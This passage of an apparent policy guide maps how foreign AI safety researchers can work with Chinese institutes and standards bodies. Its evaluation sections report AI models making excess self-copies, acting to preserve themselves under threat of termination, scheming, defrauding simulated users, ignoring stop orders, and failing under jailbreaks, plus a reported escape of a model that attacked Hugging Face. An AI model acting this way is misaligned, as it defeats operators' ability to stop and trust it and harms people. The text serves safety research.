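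There is also a harsher view, that such scholars mainly speak for the government. MERICS, a German research institute on China, argues that the country's think tanks often take Beijing's messages to meetings with foreign officials. If so, a foreigner could mistake a polite hearing for a chance to influence policy. (A scholar who carries messages out may also report back what foreigners said, which would still be useful.)

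Officials' priorities give the sceptics more support. After talking to contacts close to the regulators, Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction. The Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, also supports the sceptics' view. Its lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who is much less familiar to foreign safety researchers than Yao or Xue.

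Xue's fame abroad doesn't fully explain his prominence, however. MOST made him chair of its committee in 2019, four years before the first international AI safety summit. He has drafted Chinese policy papers and raised the risk of losing control of AI in the Party's newspaper. The Carnegie Endowment identified his institute by tracing how China makes AI rules, not by meeting him at a conference.

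Xue can therefore put ideas before officials, and "agile governance" suggests that some of his ideas are adopted. But his committee belongs to MOST, not to the CAC, and no one has traced a clause on severe risk in any published rule to him. The evidence of Fu's influence is good for diplomacy but weak for domestic regulation. Yao has great prestige, but there is little public evidence of his effect on policy.

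### How open and influential each institute is

| Institute | Highest openness for a foreigner | Influence on AI policy | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-AIIG | Joint papers, and visits by arrangement | Advice to ministries | Firm on access to officials, weak on severe risks |
| CISS | Invited talks and joint articles | Advice to ministries, mainly on diplomacy | Moderate, based mostly on Fu's career |
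| Yao's institute and the College of AI | Joint papers, and visits by arrangement | Commentary | Weak, despite Yao's standing with leaders |
| Peking University's Institute for AI | Joint papers, and visits by arrangement | Commentary, with some access to leaders | Moderate on AI in general, weak on safety |
| Peking University's law and international relations scholars | Invited talks, and visits by arrangement | Advice to ministries and legislators | Good on other subjects, weak on AI safety |

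Schwarzman Scholars and Yenching Academy are more open than any of these institutes, since foreigners can simply apply, but neither programme advises the government on AI.

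## Joint technical research with Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Beijing-AISI

Shanghai AI Laboratory is usually the best partner for a foreign researcher who has a working test for AI models, since its director also chairs WG9, the group that writes China's AI safety standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is more interested in long-term and catastrophic risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was once the obvious institution to approach first in Beijing, but it is on the US Entity List and now seems to matter less to safety policy.

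The three institutions do not issue rules, but their staff try methods on real models, publish the results, and bring what they learn to the committees and consultations where officials seek expert help. Someone drafting a standard can more easily defend a test that a Chinese laboratory has already run on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models than one described only in a foreign paper.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its backers

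Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2020, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). MERICS's *Profile* describes it as one of China's state-backed "New R&D Institutes", which usually have several sources of money and more freedom in hiring than ordinary state institutes.

The laboratory does not appear to publish its budget. It helps Shanghai's science commission award research money. In April 2025 the two issued a joint call for basic research on large models, with 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for each one-year project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025).

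The laboratory's tie to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is harder to measure. The ministry lent its name to the forum the laboratory organized at WAIC in 2026. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Shanghai news site, calls the laboratory part of China's "national strategic science and technology force". The phrase marks the laboratory as a national priority but doesn't show how much MOST directs its work.

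Zhou Bowen worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com before taking over the laboratory in 2024. He wants to build artificial general intelligence and wants more investment in safety. In July 2026 he told 澎湃新闻 that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he prefers to compare them to a climb in which every step has to be secure. He also compared advanced AI to a tiger cub that may turn on people when it grows up. He will probably be more receptive to a test that lets developers continue safely than to a proposal to stop development.

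**OpenCompass** is the laboratory's platform for testing models. It runs hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in the same way on each model so that the scores are comparable. Its safety tests include TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Adversarial GLUE, which checks how well they handle deliberately misleading inputs. Other groups created both tests, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, so the laboratory is willing to adopt outside work.

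**The safety centre** studies every stage of an AI system's development, from preparing data to releasing a product. Shanghai AI Laboratory says the centre also links universities, companies and governments. Its research follows what Zhou's team calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that plotting one against the other gives a 45-degree line.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

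In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for managing frontier AI risks. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary from the laboratory's safety team, sorts severe risks into four groups by cause: people who misuse a model, models that undermine human control, mistakes in critical systems, and a poor fit between widespread AI and society's institutions.

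For each risk, the framework covers where a model will operate, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. For a biological attack, these might be a public chatbot, a malicious user, and skill at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The analysis produces two limits, a red line for an outcome that nobody should accept and a yellow line that gives early warning that a model could contribute to it.

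| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Red | The model has crossed an intolerable limit | Suspend development, release or both until the risk falls |

The instruction to stop in the red zone is stronger than anything in CAICT's safety commitments, but no law makes a company follow it.

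*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Zhou, Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied these zones to 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None reached the red zone. A report with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas and added 13 newer models, including some from ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu and xAI.

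| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Main finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Models exploited simple flaws but mostly failed at longer attacks |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Models succeeded in 82 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the model |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flaws in 1 to 5 percent of the training data could make a model dishonest in other areas |
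| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents that built up their own memories and tools became less safe |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | The threat of termination made some models much more likely to act to preserve themselves |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

**Self-replication.** The 2025 team put each agent in charge of an overloaded service in a simulated computer cluster, where it could add copies of itself to handle the work. Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model never replicated successfully, and the middle one did so in 40 percent of trials. The largest replicated in every trial and always made more copies than the job needed, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 finished the task without making any extra copies. The test therefore measures reckless use of computing resources more directly than a tendency to escape.

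The researchers proposed treating a safety score below 0.4 as the yellow zone. They chose that number partly from the results of the same experiment, so it separates the models they tested but does not show how dangerous a score of 0.4 would be in practice. They set no numerical red line because they thought setting one would require large, realistic simulations and the judgement of infrastructure and cybersecurity experts. Their finding that no model crossed the red line therefore offers limited reassurance.

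The report also describes these results inconsistently. Its summary places only certain reasoning models in the yellow zone, but the detailed section puts the largest Qwen 2.5 model there, even though it is not a reasoning model. According to that section, reasoning tended to make models more careful. A foreign researcher could usefully repeat the test, since many of the models are public.

In a test of collusion, ten malicious agents tried to defraud 100 others on a simulated social network. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1 defrauded 41 percent of the population when they could cooperate and 17 percent when they could not. How a model ranks depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 defrauded 11 percent of the population, which gives it a safety score of 0.89, yet 76.5 percent of its private conversations with potential victims ended in fraud. A standard based only on the share of the population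 defrauded would not capture how persuasive the model was once a conversation had begun.

**Cyberattacks.** The best model in the 2026 update, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335 out of 1 on PACEbench, the laboratory's test of unaided hacking. Alibaba's Qwen3-max scored 0.190. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* states that every model failed against realistic defences, but its table gives three of them 0.333 in that category. The scores may include partial successes.

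The conclusion that autonomous hacking is a low risk is now out of date. Graylin and colleagues mention that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The method may still be useful, but it needs to be applied to newer models.

### Who worked on the framework

Besides being a sponsor, Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests for the 2025 report, and three of its staff are among the 36 people credited. The 2026 update lists its authors only under Shanghai AI Laboratory. Neither report credits a foreign institution as a partner.

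Both teams still used foreign work. The 2025 team used Inspect, a free testing toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the 2026 team used hacking challenges from CyBench, a benchmark developed at Stanford. Both were public and easy to run, which may have done more to get them adopted than any meeting.

The approach has since spread to a company, Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.AI. Five people from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu worked together on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. A framework that a developer helps write is more likely to affect what that developer releases, although the developer also has a reason to prefer limits it can meet. Concordia AI's involvement does not lift the Entity List restrictions on Zhipu.

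### An evaluator without visible legal power

Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin et al., thinks Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator of advanced models. It trains large models itself, so its staff understand how training can hide a problem and how test questions can leak into training data. They also know how to examine a model's internal workings, which outsiders can't do if they can only send the model questions.

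But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. He also found no evidence that its results automatically affect whether a regulator lets a product launch. The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it might evaluate its competitors while developing its own models and doing commercial work.

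This problem is nationwide. Asia Society concluded in 2026 that no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory can publish bad results about a model that anyone can download, as it did with Qwen and DeepSeek, but a company can apparently refuse to hand over its next model.

A state benchmark could change this. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had begun building one by July 2026. It addresses data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. That sounds closer to CAICT's tests than to the laboratory's work on self-replication. A researcher should find out who is writing the benchmark before assuming that a place in OpenCompass will lead to one in the official test.

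The laboratory's influence on standards is easier to document. MERICS reports that the laboratory leads standards work relevant to large language models, and Zhou chairs WG9. The laboratory also joined CAICT and Tsinghua in releasing the expanded safety commitments of July 2025, according to IT之家.

There is no comparable evidence that the three zones have entered policy. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has appendices on grading AI risks and managing agents, and the laboratory may be among the unnamed research institutes that helped write it. According to a Tsinghua University page listing Zhou's publications, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the 2025 report, but the page names none of them.

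### What a foreigner can do with the Shanghai laboratory

**Contributing a benchmark** is the easiest way to start, because OpenCompass is open-source and designed to let people add new tests. The contributor should supply the code, a set of tasks that is safe to publish, a scoring rule and results from at least two Chinese models. The laboratory also offers DeepSafe, a safety toolkit with more than 25 datasets, which may suit a small test better.

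The laboratory's work on self-replication is a good match for the researcher in Munich who can check whether an agent's shutdown function works. The laboratory's simulated cluster already records whether an agent makes unnecessary copies of itself. The researcher could propose adding a step in which an operator orders the agent to stop and the test counts any copies still running a minute later. If the laboratory ran this test on three models by March 2027, the drafters of the agent standard would have Chinese results before their draft is likely to appear.

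For a joint paper, the best person to contact is often a junior researcher who ran the relevant experiment. Zhou told 澎湃新闻 that committees led by young researchers help set priorities and allocate resources, and that staff can pitch unusual ideas without a long application. One doctoral student won enough support for an idea to lead a larger team than some senior researchers do. A foreign researcher would need a collaborator at the laboratory to submit an idea through this process.

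**A foreigner with a post at a university in Shanghai may be able to apply for grants that a visitor cannot.** NYU Shanghai advertised the 2025 grant call to its own researchers. The call supported basic research, such as algorithms that help robots learn, and allowed no more than two projects in each subject. A safety proposal would have to fit one of the listed subjects.

A foreign researcher can visit Shanghai AI Laboratory or take a job there. A seminar during WAIC week is easier to arrange than a long stay, for which the laboratory would have to host the researcher and decide which computers and unreleased models they could use. An employee could see more of the laboratory's work but would be joining a state-backed developer, which would affect later grants or security clearances at home. The contract should specify whether the employee may publish results that make the laboratory's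 models look bad.

A collaboration can fail even when everyone likes the research, especially if it depends on one contact. Five of the 36 people credited in the 2025 report had already left the team when it came out. Naming a second contact and keeping the code where both sides can reach it reduces this risk. The laboratory may also treat the joint paper as the end of the project, so before starting, the foreign partner can ask whether anyone on the team works on a WG9 standard and would show the results to its drafters.

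Leakage is a more serious problem here than at a policy institute because the laboratory also builds models. The foreign partner should keep detailed questions about pathogens out of the shared code.

### BAAI and its declining role in safety policy

Zhang Hongjiang founded BAAI in 2018 after holding senior posts at Microsoft and the software company Kingsoft. He is still its founding chairman, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), and now works as an investor. MOST and Beijing's city government supported the academy from the start. Wang Zhongyuan, previously at the video company Kuaishou, became its president in 2024.

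BAAI develops AI models and has done some technical safety research, but it has done more for safety by bringing people together. In 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles with universities and companies. Its annual conference, normally held in June, included a safety forum in 2023 and 2024. Foreign speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. BAAI was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

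Zhang still speaks forcefully about the danger. In September 2026 he told Yicai Global that developers should put more effort into testing models' reliability and security than into extending their capabilities. The escaped OpenAI model worried him because nobody had designed it to be malicious. He also called for cross-border supervision and said national interests must yield when humanity's survival is at risk.

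He gave that interview in Singapore, as a respected scientist and investor. It shows what BAAI's founder thinks, but not that ministries still turn to the academy for advice. BAAI's weight in safety policy has probably fallen since 2024, for three reasons:

- **The meetings moved.** The dialogues' next meeting in China after Beijing was in Shanghai, and WAIC has become the main gathering for safety researchers.
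- **Other bodies took the visible jobs.** Shanghai AI Laboratory's director chairs WG9, and Zeng Yi, who once led BAAI's work on AI ethics, now runs his own institute. Triolo's account of the safety bodies at WAIC in 2026 doesn't mention BAAI.
- **The Entity List discouraged partners.** Since March 2025, foreign universities have had a reason to choose another institute, even for work that the US rules allow.

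The third reason also weakens the evidence, because foreigners who avoid BAAI will hear less about what it does and may wrongly conclude that it has lost influence in China. BAAI could still advise the city government or MOST in private. A named role in a new AI safety standard or a government drafting group would be good evidence that it has kept its influence.

Researchers can still use BAAI's conference to meet people from other institutions. Anyone who wants to speak in June should write to the organizers by February with a published result and a talk title. Joint work is better suited to data and code that are already public, and anyone handling American technology should get advice first. A long visit or a job is a poor choice for most safety researchers, because it raises legal difficulties under the Entity List and offers no clear path to the people who write rules.

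Even a public talk at BAAI's conference may lead a foreign employer to object to seeing its name on the programme, and the audience at the safety forum may already agree with the speaker. The best use of the trip may be a private meeting with someone from a ministry's research institute who came for the main conference.

### Zeng Yi and Beijing-AISI

Zeng Yi leads Beijing-AISI and is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he heads a laboratory on brain-inspired AI. He also belongs to MOST's national committee on AI governance and served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, he lists affiliations with Long-term AI, a group concerned with AI's distant future, and with the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means ensuring that AI systems more capable than people act in line with human intentions.

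The city's science authorities award the title of Beijing Key Laboratory, so the title is good evidence of municipal recognition. Beijing-AISI's national standing is less clear. It is not China's national AI safety institute, although its English name resembles those of the American and British institutes, and no known rule gives it the power to test companies' models. Zeng's place on the MOST committee gives him access to national policymakers, but it doesn't give everyone who works for him the same standing.

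The institute also works on immediate problems. When the spread of the OpenClaw agent alarmed Chinese officials in 2026, it released a tool for checking the agent's security, as AI Safety in China reported. The tool was probably more useful to officials that month than a paper on superintelligence would have been, and it is a good model for a first joint project.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI safety into 20 main areas and 94 narrower ones. Seven of the main areas are basic, such as privacy and illegal use. Five concern newer dangers, including threats to human survival and risks involving robots and scientific research. The other eight cover uses such as medicine, finance and government.

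The team tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Most models did well on tests of basic safety and of safety in particular industries. They did worse when acting as agents, helping with science or controlling robots, and in scenarios involving catastrophic risk. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a person told them to stop.

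Claude models were the safest overall, followed by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. Meta's Llama models looked safe when the researchers asked for harmful material directly, but failed far more often under jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, did worse on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. The researchers see this as evidence that stronger reasoning can reduce safety, although one pair of models isn't enough to establish a general rule.

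The benchmark covers more subjects than the Shanghai framework, but its overall ranking is harder to interpret because it depends on a judgement about how much insults, privacy, robots and human extinction each matter. A company could rise in the ranking through many small gains on common harms while remaining weak on a rare and disastrous one. The scores for single areas are therefore more useful to someone writing a standard.

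Tong and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including the Shanghai report, for giving too little attention to unforeseen dangers and relying too much on existing datasets. Their own basic safety questions also draw on a survey of existing datasets. Their benchmark's coverage of agents and catastrophic risks is more original, and a foreign researcher with new tasks could add the most there.

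**Joining the work.** The benchmark's code is public, and the paper lists email addresses for Zhao Feifei and Zeng. One of the benchmark's basic areas covers whether an agent accepts interruption, so the Munich researcher could offer to add the shutdown test. A message to Zhao with ten sample tasks and results from one model already in the benchmark would be easier to act on than a proposal for a large partnership.

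The World Internet Conference's 2025 safety report is a clear precedent for joint writing. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led it, and about 40 experts contributed, according to AI Safety in China. That report involved policy recommendations, and the benchmark paper lists only Chinese affiliations, so a foreign co-author on the next version would be a small step forward.

Beijing-AISI has no well-known visiting programme, so a longer stay would depend on an invitation from Zeng or a senior colleague. The formal host might be the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead. Visitors should find out which of the two will sign the invitation, because export-control and university rules can differ between them. Anyone considering a job should also ask which would employ them.

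The main danger is that a project will reach only people who already worry about extreme risks. Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Zeng's group and Tsinghua work out which risks are worth testing for. A collaborator at Beijing-AISI may therefore help get a risk taken seriously but lack the engineers to build a routine test for it. If the work goes well, the next step is to ask Shanghai AI Laboratory to reproduce it.

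### Openness and influence of the three laboratories

| Body | Highest openness for a foreigner | Influence on AI policy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Joint papers and open-source benchmarks, with visits by arrangement | Drafting standards | Firm for Zhou's role in WG9, weak for the effect of the three zones |
| BAAI | Invited talks, with joint work limited by the Entity List | Commentary, with possible private advice | Weak since 2024 |
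| Beijing-AISI | Joint reports and open-source benchmarks, with visits by arrangement | Advice to ministries, through Zeng | Moderate for Zeng's access, weak for the benchmark |

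## What the China AI Safety and Development Association can and cannot do for a foreign researcher

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the network that China presents as its AI safety institute. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, and it can arrange for a foreign researcher to meet people from several of them at once. It doesn't test models or write rules, and it appears to have no staff of its own, so any work that follows a meeting has to go through a member. The best first contact is I-AIIG at Tsinghua, which helped run both the association's launch and its most recent known event.

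### From Bletchley to Paris

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the governments that promised to build a network of safety institutes. That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts took part in individual meetings.

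Sheehan argues that China needed an institute before anyone would consider inviting it. DigiChina suggested that the organizers may have preferred like-minded countries, or that Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then being left out. All three explanations may be true.

By then, experts in China were already asking for a Chinese AI safety institute. In June 2024, BAAI's annual conference held a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. Several of the Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after comments from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute.

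A month later the Party gave AI safety its most authoritative endorsement yet. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the leadership sets economic and social plans for the next five years, adopted a decision that included the goal of an AI safety supervision and regulation system. The decision listed this goal with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks it covered. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province called in *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The decision did not require anyone to create a safety institute, but Singer and colleagues report that some people took it as a sign that the leadership might care about frontier risks.

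Several groups then tried to become that institute. A safety body opened in Shanghai in July 2024, and Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI followed in September. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Websites also appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. One of them, run anonymously, used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to control the new body.

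On 11 February 2025, I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, called the association China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, a role that neither the Shanghai newcomer nor Beijing-AISI had won. I-AIIG's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports more than 150 registrations on site and 140,000 viewers online. Tegmark also spoke, and people from Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, attended.

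### The eight members

| Member | Its part in the association |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Provides the address and phone number, and hosts or co-hosts events |
| Peking University | No prominent part so far |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its director, Zhou Bowen, is one of the listed leaders |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao's research institute in Shanghai, which helped organize the launch |
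| BAAI | Hosted the 2024 panel, but is on the US Entity List |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employs Zeng Yi, so he takes part although Beijing-AISI is not a member |
| CAICT | Issued the expanded company safety commitments under the association's name |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Unclear |

CCID is an unexpected member of the association, since it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy before 2025. It belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also offers testing services to the military industry, which a foreign university's research-security office may ask about. Singer and colleagues guess that CCID joined either to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to speak for economic development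 among members who mostly care about safety. CCID's head, Zhang Li, took part in the association's 2025 forum, which is consistent with either guess.

Two of the association's members belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the rest are universities and research institutes. None belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so a researcher who wants to change a CAC test won't find the body responsible for it among the members.

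### Why China chose a network, and its tie to the NDRC

The government avoided choosing among existing institutions by joining them together. Canada, France and India had recently built their safety institutes the same way. Paul Triolo writes in Graylin and colleagues that China also relies on overlapping institutions in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology.

Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, gave the less flattering explanation that no Chinese institution led the field in AI safety and that the government may not have decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be true, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid favoring one institution. Either way, the members keep their own jobs and budgets, and nothing suggests that the association can give them orders.

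Some evidence suggests that the association is tied to the NDRC. Sheehan and others heard privately that it sits under the NDRC. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said publicly that the institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called this the first public confirmation by an official. But government support does not necessarily mean supervision, and Huo did not say which ministry was in charge.

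If the private accounts are right, the association's best official connection is to the agency that reportedly coordinates AI policy across ministries. This connection would be more useful for a proposal about national priorities or international cooperation than for one about the pass mark in a chatbot test.

### How it differs from the British and American institutes

Most of what outsiders know about the association's design comes from Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of relevant Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They could establish dates and wording from documents, but they could learn who had pushed for what only from interviews, and the small circle of people who knew had reason to describe the launch as a success. The study is therefore more reliable on the association's structure than on its influence.

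| | British and American institutes | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government bodies | A network of eight existing institutions |
| Testing advanced models | Yes, including for dangerous biological and hacking abilities | No, though some members do |
| Safety research | Yes | Only through members |
| Dealing with institutes abroad | One task among several | The main task |
| Advising the government | Yes, from inside it | Reported, but without a published example |

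The difference in resources was just as large. By mid-2025 the British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. There is no public sign that it has gained any of these since. I-AIIG published the report of the association's July 2026 meeting.

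The Party's 2024 decision had called for a system of supervision. Elmgren and colleagues describe what China built as more of an "engagement platform".

### What the association has done since its launch

In Paris, the association presented a launch document with six proposals for international cooperation. The proposals would put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and have national safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. They also covered misuse by terrorists, shared safety research and help for developing countries.

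Singer and colleagues reproduce the English and Chinese texts, which differ slightly. The English calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese calls only for early warning of such systems, without thresholds. But it proposes a global expert group for "testing and evaluation" as well as for identifying risks, where the English has "assessment". Anyone citing the document to a Chinese official should use the Chinese version.

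The association's first large event after Paris was a three-hour plenary session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. It was easy to follow from abroad because CGTN's *Live* (2025) streamed it, describing it as a public forum. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but CAICT's reports later that year and in January 2026 said little or nothing about this risk.

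Before this conference, Singer and colleagues had called it an early test of the association's domestic influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. The association released the expanded company commitments, which mention frontier risks without defining them and omit the original version's references to agents and robots.

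On 18 July 2026, during the same conference, the association co-hosted a closed evening meeting with three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 70 people came. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

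Yao opened the meeting with his team's latest work on automated testing of frontier models. He named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a way to rate how mature an organization's safety work is. TC260's WG9 has a project on the same subject, so attendees could have heard about an idea that was being developed into a standard.

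Seventeen months after its launch, the association was still using part of the open discussion to consider the role of AI safety research institutions like itself.

The association's stated purpose is contact with foreign safety institutes, but it has few public results. The international network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed nine participants, including the European Commission but not China. Conference delegates from six countries attended the 2026 dialogue, but I-AIIG doesn't say whether any of them worked for a safety institute. The association appears not to have run a joint test with any foreign institute.

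Members have done more on their own than through the association. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The British institute had approached Chinese organizations before the association existed.

### How to write, visit or take part

The association has no known fellowship, job scheme or membership for foreigners. Its website, cnaisi.cn, had several dead links when it appeared in early 2025, and it listed ten experts without explaining their roles. The site was still online in spring 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, consulted it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The association's phone number and address are both at Tsinghua, so an email to a named researcher at Tsinghua's I-AIIG will probably get a faster answer.

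It helps to search in Chinese because the English name has varied between "Association" and "Network", and between "Safety and Development" and "Development and Safety", sometimes on the same institute's website. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), has stayed the same.

The clearest example of a successful visit is from 6 March 2026. Staff and visiting researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met experts from the association and CAICT at I-AIIG. According to I-AIIG (2026), both sides presented research. The visitors spoke about how to regulate frontier AI within existing rules, design international agreements on extreme risks, and check compliance. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua spoke about governing human-like AI, a month before the CAC issued its final rule on that subject.

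Other small groups could copy this format. In autumn, they could ask I-AIIG for a half-day in March, offer two or three short talks, name a Chinese paper they would like to discuss, and ask whether someone from the association and CAICT could come. Visitors with less to offer than the Safe AI Forum, which already knew many of these people through the dialogues, could ask to join a visit that a better-known organization is planning.

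The July dialogue is harder to enter because the hosts decide who comes. A researcher who will be in Shanghai anyway could write to I-AIIG in April with a one-page summary of a result on testing or on mutual recognition of standards. Embassy science officials attended in 2026, so researchers can also take an official route by briefing the science section of their own country's embassy in Beijing and asking it to raise a point. This takes little effort and is open to people from countries that have no AI talks with China.

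The researcher in Munich should not rely on the association to get the shutdown test into Chinese rules, because the draft agent standard will probably be out before the July dialogue. The association would be more useful after the draft is out. If the German and Chinese tests turned out to be similar, the July dialogue would be a good place to ask whether each country could accept the other's results.

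Because BAAI is a member, nobody should send unpublished American technology to the association as a whole. It is safer to send it to a specific member other than BAAI, after the usual checks, or to discuss only published work.

### Platform for worried experts or front for diplomacy

Singer and colleagues consider the association a significant victory for a group of experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. They argue that its launch gave them a formal platform and more political capital to use at home. As evidence, they cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. But the association was only two months old at the time. If its leaders influenced that text, they probably did so through their earlier work and contacts.

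A sceptic could say that China wanted a seat in international talks and built the minimum needed to claim one. The association's name offers some support for this view, since it puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese, as does the lack of a Chinese website. Geopolitechs predicted in early 2025, correctly so far, that the network would mainly represent China in dialogues and was unlikely to test models soon.

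Later events give the optimists some evidence, though not much about the association itself. Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the Politburo session, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. He had not spoken publicly about such risks before, and he may or may not have raised them with the Politburo. A year later Xi spoke about safety at the same conference, and a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported in a headline that the CAC had flagged loss of control as a risk.

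These statements show that concern about severe risks has spread among Chinese leaders and regulators, but not that the association spread it. The CAC and TC260, which have issued the important warnings and frameworks, are both outside the network. Even so, Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

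The strongest link between the association's people and actual rules is TC260's WG9, which Zhou Bowen chairs. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. AI Safety in China lists the other three as one from CNCERT, one from a research institute of the police ministry and one from a national centre for evaluating information security. Zhou and Wei received these posts a year after the Paris launch, as the optimists would expect. But TC260 had good reason to choose them regardless of the association, because Zhou runs China's most capable testing laboratory and Wei works for its best-known testing academy.

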